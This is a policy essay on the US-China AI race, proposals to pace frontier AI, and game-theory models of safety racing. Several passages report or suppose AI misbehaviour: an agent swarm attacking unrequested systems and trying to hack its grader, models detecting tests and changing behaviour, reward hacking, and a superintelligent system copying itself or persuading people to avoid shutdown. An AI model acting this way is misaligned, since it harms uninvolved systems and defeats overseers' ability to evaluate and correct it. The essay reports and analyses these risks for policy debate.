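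Transformer gives many examples of American technology companies citing Chinese competition in policy debates. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. According to the AI Now Institute, his colleague Sheryl Sandberg cited Chinese competition a year later in response to calls to break up large technology companies. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a paper on this history with the Transformer writer, so the article is not independent support for his view.

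These examples show who profited from the narrative, but it could still be true. Chinese writers also describe a contest. The scholar Di Dongsheng discusses "Sino-US strategic competition in the age of artificial intelligence" in *China's AI Strategy* (Di, 2025), an essay that borrows Mao's slogan about encircling the cities from the countryside. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a 2025 literature review, reports critics' view that the narrative exaggerates China's AI capabilities. That view is much harder to defend now that Moonshot is about three months behind Anthropic.

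There is no good public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. Rendall and colleagues add that China lacks the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. There are only small signs of these, such as the advice, cited by Amadori and colleagues, that Chinese AI leaders avoid travelling to the United States.

American policy has not always looked like a race to superintelligence either. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction", and the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a contest for customers with no moment at which one side has won. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that military AI has no such moment either,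 as dangerous capabilities keep accumulating and knowledge leaks to rivals.

The common reply is that even a false narrative matters, because it can start the race it describes. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports this as a central warning in a Cambridge University essay collection. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative becomes widely accepted. There is a Cold War precedent. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it expanded its missile force anyway, and the Soviet Union spent much of the decade catching up.

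Something similar may already be happening on a small scale. The Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, came out while experts were meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at the meeting, reported that one Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes how the race narrative could change Chinese policy by weakening the people who would otherwise argue for caution.

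### How China read the slowdown debate

In an essay of September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI and asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also asked for action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese commentators paid most attention to these proposed restrictions on China.

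An editorial in Global Times, a state outlet that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a second Global Times article on People's Daily Online, attributed the proposals to Anthropic's business interests. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

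The newspaper then extended the criticism to Amodei's American opponents. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the industry analyst Ma Jihua said that Johnson and other officials want to keep American dominance by going fast, while the companies want to keep it by slowing everyone else down. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the companies' warnings a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not produced an overwhelming lead.

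Global Times chooses which experts to quote, so their agreement is weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general. It does show how the state wanted its readers to see the debate, and that view has some basis. According to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Amodei said that democracies should slow down only as much as they could while keeping their lead over China. From Beijing, this looks like an offer in which China gives up chips and the United States gives up only the speed it can spare.

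But the commentators missed that Amodei, unlike Johnson, wanted American companies to improve their models more slowly. If the companies did, the most capable AI in the world would improve more slowly, which would benefit China too if the dangers are real. Ma's prediction suggests a test, which is whether American companies slow down. Until they do, only the parts of the proposal that hold China back can take effect, and Chinese readers will find it easy to believe that holding China back was always the purpose.

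These commentators still treat AI as dangerous. Chen's article lists recent incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI and argues that the winner of a race could not escape such risks. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the paper that the effort to contain China was pushing safety aside in Washington. Many American critics of the race share this complaint.

### What follows for American policy

If China is racing to superintelligence and will continue whatever the United States does, the United States would lose its lead within months of slowing down. To avoid this, it would also have to slow China through export controls and better security, or reach an agreement that both sides could verify. Appeals to Chinese restraint would achieve little without verification.

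If China is not racing, much of its frontier progress comes from repeating what American laboratories have already shown to work. Slower American progress would leave China less to copy, so the gap might shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. It would still shrink, because Chinese companies want customers and compete with one another. But American safety rules would do little harm to US security. The United States would gain more from cheap electricity, useful open models and help for businesses that want to adopt AI than from reaching the next frontier model a few weeks sooner.

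A third possibility is that China will race only if the United States does. American acceleration would then help create the rival it is supposed to beat, and talk of dominance would do damage even if no policy followed. Restraint would be worth more than in the other cases because it could also keep China from racing.

While Washington talks about winning, it is hard to tell from outside whether China would race anyway or is reacting to the United States, because its behavior would look much the same. Some steps would be strong evidence of a race, such as pooling companies' chips for one enormous training run or ordering laboratories to stop publishing their best models. Washington can watch for these while it requires safety measures that delay American developers by days or weeks. A long halt would also test China's intentions, but with a much longer delay.

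The public evidence best fits the view that China is a fast follower. Its government mainly wants AI for the economy, its companies want AGI but lack the compute to lead, and its officials are becoming more interested in more advanced AI. American policy can probably still influence whether that interest turns into a race.

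## Why do others want to slow down?

People who want AI to advance more slowly make three main arguments. Nobody yet knows how to keep very powerful AI under human control, and finding out will take time. A race could lead to war, because a country that expects to lose may attack first. And the winner could use AI to concentrate power at home. The last two arguments would apply even if AI always did exactly what its owners wanted.

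### The events of September 2026

The call to slow down came partly from inside AI companies. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts.

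Coxon blamed competition. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, which also reports that he gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

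In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. Second, there was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

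Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei expected this to need government help because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law, for example, often forbids rivals to agree to hold back products.
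3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

The plan is cautious about China. Amodei argues that if democracies did not build AI, they would leave it to authoritarian powers, and that the United States need not lose its lead under coordinated pacing. Anthropic had argued similarly in an essay about the two countries in 2028, saying that democracies "must lead" and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrates it. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

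Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, responded favourably. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Agreeing did not commit any of them to a particular speed, and Trump soon rejected the idea.

### Safety methods lag behind capability

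The argument about control starts with how developers train AI. They cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they reward behaviour that seems to match it. Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. The swarm's attack on its grader was an extreme example.

Training also rewards a model's behaviour regardless of the reason behind it. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get high scores may behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. Developers cannot fully determine through testing which one they have built, because frontier models can often recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

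People could correct these faults after release if they could always switch the model off, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would be possible with superintelligence. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. A very capable one might copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues conclude that people would have to stop such a system before it became superintelligent.

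The political scientist James Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define an intelligence that is assumed to be beyond our understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. This answers Fearon's objection, but it does not show how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential threat or that it posed none.

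The summer's incident is better evidence than the theory because it actually happened, at a leading company, without anyone intending it. It shows that developers could not reliably control the agents they already had. A swarm that takes over the internet is still Amodei's forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns only that full recursive self-improvement "might" increase the risk of losing control.

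A slowdown helps only if safety researchers can use the time. Amodei thinks they could not have used it well in 2023, when over a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

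The same reasoning could justify waiting again, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models. Amodei's answer has to be that next year's models may also be able to do catastrophic damage. The best time to slow down is when models are capable enough to study but not yet very dangerous. If the summer's incident is typical, that time is now and may not last long.

Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes the safety problem harder by leaving less time for research, encouraging secrecy and discouraging the United States and China from working on safety together. Responsible developers may also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one then decides for everybody. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41%.

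### A rival may strike before it loses

Rendall and colleagues argue that a large lead in AI could make the United States less secure, whereas some supporters of going faster expect it to make the country secure.

Governments cannot measure an enemy's AI nearly as well as they can count its missiles, so each side might believe that it would win a war. One side might also not know that the other had already broken into its military computers. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union already partly automated that decision with its "dead hand" system.

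The greatest danger is preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects to be much weaker later. Rendall and colleagues say this might not happen, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, bombs or cyberattacks might fail to destroy a rival's AI programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a possible cause of war.

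A government that does not believe in superintelligence will not start a war over it, but it will not prepare for losing control of AI either. Leaders who become more careful after hearing warnings about superintelligence could also decide that they cannot let a rival build it first.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways to reduce the risk of war. They point out that China could attack out of fear even if the fear were mistaken. They use "trampling" for the worst case, in which the United States uses a decisive advantage in AI to end another country's existence as an independent state. They use "restraint" to mean a credible American promise never to do this, even if the United States could. Such a promise would not require the United States to develop AI more slowly.

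The promise would not have to be perfect. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that it would then trample China. Multiplied together, these give a 12.5% chance of being trampled. If American assurances cut the last figure to 20%, the total falls to 5%, which may be too low to justify a nuclear war. The assurances might not have to last forever either, because China could expect to catch up.

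Patell and Guest answer the objection that government promises are irrelevant because companies build American AI. They reply that the military already buys AI from these companies, that the government may become more closely involved with them, and that foreign governments may link them to the state anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's champion Go program, as a sign of American state power.

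The other objection is that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that avoiding a war with a country of similar strength is in America's own interest. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the situation stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

Making the promise believable is much harder. Normally a government can show that it is sincere by staking something, such as its reputation, on keeping its word. But an aggressive government might gain so much from dominating the world that it would accept almost any such loss. It could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough, and by then other countries might be unable to punish it. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem". Their "type shift problem" is that intentions can change. A sincere president may be followed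 by an aggressive one, or may become aggressive once dominance is within reach.

They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible. Other ideas in the paper include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide a model's behaviour, and changing how the US government authorises the use of powerful AI. The most reliable guarantees may need technology that does not exist yet. Patell and Guest think restraint is worth comparing with other strategies, but do not claim it is the best one.

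The risk of war is a stronger argument against seeking a huge lead than against developing AI quickly. A country three months behind has little reason to start a nuclear war, because it can expect to catch up. The two-year lead that Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted for safety would be much more frightening, especially if AI improved quickly during those two years. His strategy has to assume that China would not attack during that time. Slower progress would give both governments more time to build trust, though it would help little if the leader still intended to eventually dominate the other.

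### Winning could concentrate power at home

Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship applies to the United States too. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly might empower "internal dictators", since governments and leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests. Solving alignment would not remove this danger and might increase it, because the AI would then serve those interests.

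Patell and Guest's type shift problem applies here too. If Chinese leaders have reason to doubt that the US would keep its current intentions once it had absolute power, so do Americans. Some measures that would reassure China, such as limits on who can use the most powerful AI and for what, would also protect US citizens.

Company heads could also gain too much power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and wants society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Amodei partly agrees, writing that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate.

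This argument supports a slowdown only if Congress and the courts use the extra time to set limits on AI-based power. A long slowdown by the United States alone might also let China take the lead, and China's one-party government has fewer checks on power. People who worry mainly about dictatorship therefore have good reason to want legal limits in the United States now, but less reason to want a long American pause that does not also slow China.

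### Pacing, a conditional pause and a ban

Supporters of slowing down disagree about how far to go.

| Policy | What developers would do | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Keep improving frontier models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up | Amodei, with general support from Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella |
| Conditional pause | Stop some work when a model fails a safety test, and resume after fixing the problem | Alaga and Schuett; Amodei, for limits set by law |
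| Ban | Not build superintelligence, at least until there is good reason to think it safe | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares; Anthony Aguirre |

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats pacing as a way to influence when AI above a certain capability level appears. The group prefers an international effort but thinks the United States could start with its own companies, partly because Chinese developers would then have weaker American models to learn from.

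Alaga and Schuett set out the best-known version of a conditional pause in *Coordinated pausing*. A developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, the developer pauses some of its work and tells its competitors, who pause similar work. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards. A conditional pause requires no slowdown while models pass, but it depends on good tests, and tests are less reliable when models can recognise them.

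Yudkowsky and Soares argue for an international ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 letter, and has also argued against developing superhuman general-purpose AI. Amodei still calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects AI to bring great benefits, and believes that developers can make it safe. If Anthropic stopped believing that, he writes, it would stop building AI.

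Late in 2026, writers also debated whether Anthropic or OpenAI should stop alone, an idea they called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised his argument. Häggström (2026) supports SURA in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. But if competitors carried on, stopping would delay the danger only by the extra time they took to reach it. The case for SURA therefore depends heavily on raising awareness, in the hope that such a dramatic step would persuade governments to act.

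### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. In September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps increase oversight but don't limit the speed of AI development.

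In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30), Amodei (2026) proposed turning the plan into law. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally, since a model can cause harm before release. The government or licensed testers could block a release or further training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also impose a form of conditional pause by barring companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

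The newest proposal was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, but its researchers can still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

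The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model speeds up research, because the company can keep using its old one in the meantime. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by a little over two days and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If it doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore has more effect as self-improvement gets stronger, which is useful, but a 14-day wait would still achieve very little.

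Häggström reaches a similar conclusion with a calculation that is more generous to Anthropic. He assumes that all progress stops during each wait and that six generations of models remain before humans lose control. Even then, the 14-day rule would delay that loss of control by only 84 days. Amodei favours longer waits required by law, but has not adopted them at Anthropic while competitors remain free to ignore them.

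Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident caused the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company was also moving over 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse.

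### Are the companies acting out of self-interest?

Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, preparing to go public and telling investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A leading company could gain from rules that stop others from overtaking it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Chinese commentators and David Sacks made similar accusations.

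The training delay does not fully answer this objection. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. Investors may have thought a reputation for safety was worth more than six weeks' delay. But one day's share price is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, and Anthropic could still lose customers if competitors release better models during the delay.

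Self-interest doesn't explain some of the other facts well. Coxon gave up shares in the company just before it went public. Over 1,300 employees asked for pacing in July, though many of them probably stood to gain from faster growth. The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, while the usual worry about regulatory capture is that rules will burden small newcomers. The law would also let outsiders block Anthropic's own models.

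The support of Altman and Musk is weaker evidence. Companies that are behind also gain if the leader slows down, and agreeing with an essay commits them to nothing. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched xAI the same year. Huang also has a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, since Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires.

Motives matter most in deciding who should control the speed. They have no bearing on whether AI agents attacked systems they weren't instructed to attack. If companies may be serving themselves, the public has good reason not to let them set the pace or judge their own compliance. This supports government rules and independent inspectors, but not going faster.

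### Has anything slowed?

The public record of October and November 2026 shows no slowdown. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose heads had all agreed on a slowdown, each released a stronger model within about ten weeks of Amodei's essay. The top score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index rose by more than four points between late October and mid-November.

Training and testing a frontier model usually takes months, so much of the work on these models probably came before Amodei's essay. The releases are therefore not a fair test of whether the companies slowed their research, but they do show that none of the three held back a nearly finished product for long. If research slowed after September, the effect should appear in the models of early 2027.

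A more direct measure of progress is also available in how well models predict unseen text, which improves as pretraining gets better. OpenAI published data on this for its successive models in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is one company's data, and much of it comes from before September, but it supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up.

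Because progress has accelerated, six weeks at the 2026 pace brings about as much improvement in prediction as nearly ten months did before. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore postpones a lot of progress but gives its safety researchers only six more weeks. The company would need about nine such delays to gain the extra year that Amodei hoped for.

One company's delay also does little to slow frontier AI development. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, OpenAI or Google could overtake Anthropic while it waits, and the most capable AI would improve almost as fast as before. The American lead over China would hardly change either. Lotz reports in a later article that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day of the second essay, but that alone would not delay its models.

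By early December 2026, Anthropic had slowed part of its work, while the industry had accepted more inspection but no common limit on speed. This fits Amodei's argument that voluntary steps are not enough and that companies need rules that bind their competitors too. It also fits Häggström's complaint that Anthropic will not slow down much until it has such rules.

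## When does a race make developers cut safety?

Dario Amodei will not adopt longer waits at Anthropic while its competitors are free to ignore them. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when competition like this makes developers take risks they would rather avoid. Their models are far too simple to predict what the United States and China will do, but they are useful for finding which assumptions an argument about the race depends on.

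### Why a leader may take risks

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a fixed capability, c.
2. Each team picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
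4. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI works safely. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The "enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI is safe, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. To win instead, it has to make up the leader's head start by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety level must be just below s − lead. That is also its chance of winning safely, and therefore its payoff. Undercutting the leader pays when

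s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to undercut it, so it picks the safety level s = lead/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula with only a brief explanation.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader sets its safety level s at 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster. The follower then gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it accepts defeat, and no more than 0.2 if it undercuts the leader's safety. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.24 by accepting defeat but almost 0.3 by undercutting, so it would race.

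Doubling the lead to 0.6 makes the leader completely safe, while halving it to 0.15 raises the chance of disaster to 75%. If the lead stays at 0.3, lowering enmity to 0.3 also makes the leader completely safe, and raising it to 1 increases the chance of disaster to 70%.

This formula measures a lead relative to the time a team would save by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions took ten months, a three-month lead would count as 0.3. If they took three months, the same lead would count as 1, and the leader could take every precaution without falling behind. The model therefore supports the argument that a lead allows developers to be safer, but only when the lead is long compared with the time that precautions take.

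In the derivation, the leader's safety depends on the follower's enmity, not the leader's own. If the United States leads, its safety depends on how much China fears an American victory. The promises of restraint that Patell and Guest discuss as a way to prevent war could therefore also let American developers be more careful. A policy that extends the lead can reduce the leader's safety if it frightens the follower. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 but the follower's enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.44.

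Enmity might be very high in a contest for world power. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

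### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also let chance decide each team's capability, between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. They then compare three situations, depending on what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
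|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals'. Teams that don't know they are behind, or that a rival is close behind them, have no special reason to cut precautions. More knowledge usually adds danger, but in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters less, it is safer for each team to know every team's position than to know only its own.

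Adding teams usually raises the risk because the leading teams are more likely to be close. If the maximum capability is 2, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The effect reverses only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a lot. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. That would be a large task because there are many teams. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

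A newer model gives a similar result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

### Can better safety knowledge raise the risk?

In the 2013 model, the race happens once and nobody learns anything. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two countries that learn as they compete. In each period, a country may reach a higher level of knowledge. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the country a better chance of winning the race but is more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both countries. The technology is safe at the highest of the three levels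 of knowledge.

Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can sometimes increase the danger. In one example, enmity is low (0.3) and one country is a level ahead. When the powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time, both countries always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the follower waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the follower catches up, both use the weaker version. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both countries to deploy the powerful version they had been holding back, and the total risk would rise.

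Stafford and colleagues call this "risk compensation". It stops once a technology is so safe that both countries would deploy it at every stage anyway, since further improvements then reduce the total risk. Bitter rivals reach this point sooner because they are willing to deploy more dangerous technology. If the United States and China are bitter rivals, sharing safety methods is less likely to backfire than it would be between more cautious countries. The most dangerous methods to share are those that make a system look safe enough to use but leave much of the risk.

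They also find that a bigger lead does not always mean more safety. A follower that is far behind gives up, and one that is level with the leader can wait for a safer version. A follower in between may see cutting corners as its only chance. If enmity is high and the follower's weaker technology still has a good chance of winning, the total risk falls when the follower catches up. If enmity is moderate or the follower has little chance, a close race is more dangerous, as in the 2013 model.

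The models give different results because the follower can do different things in each. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, the leader always wins, and the danger comes from the safety it gives up to stay ahead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower has a real chance of winning, or of causing a disaster, whenever it deploys. A country three months behind with capable models of its own is closer to this second case, so a somewhat longer American lead could make China more reckless. Lower enmity never raises the risk in either model.

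### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement to hold back would fail without enforcement because each side would gain by breaking it.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will join, and the hare if not. If countries are in this kind of game, each prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back too. Both could still race, but they would do so out of mistrust.

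In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when one game turns into the other. In their model, two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach it gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If they choose the same path, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

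When the other country is cautious, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and adds the cost c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game has the structure of a stag hunt. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the payoffs are:

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | Shared cost of 3 (stag hunt) |
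|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a shared cost of 3, a country that expects its rival to be cautious would rather be cautious too and get 6 than accelerate alone and get 5. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it will also accelerate, since 3 is better than 1. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above two thirds. That threshold is the gain from accelerating, 2, divided by the shared cost, so at a cost of 10 it falls to 20%. The more a country fears disaster, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will cooperate.

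The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the same question in terms of the probability of doom. Each side decides whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that builds alone either wins or, with some probability, causes a disaster that ruins both. The game becomes a stag hunt when that probability is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from disaster. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If disaster is 9 times as bad, it is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

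By this formula, many of the people building AI should think they are in a stag hunt, since Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. But a commenter on the post points out that leaders may value winning very highly. A leader who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing may expect to die before the cure arrives if there is a long pause. The threshold then rises, and a 10% risk may no longer be enough to make that leader prefer restraint.

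In the post's model, the threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a country that races alone does not lose to its rival. In that case, the prospect of a terrible loss does not by itself prove that a country has to race, though officials often treat it as proof. A country that fears defeat more will, however, want stronger evidence before it trusts that its rival has stopped.

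Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a "trust dilemma" and argue that the usual reasons for racing also count against it. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both are true, a race also raises the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of AI, so a country that expects the advantage should take those risks seriously too.

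Pessimists reply that the danger has no effect on what each country does. If a rival will race anyway, a country faces the same shared harm whether or not it races, so the harm gives it no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise concludes that players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

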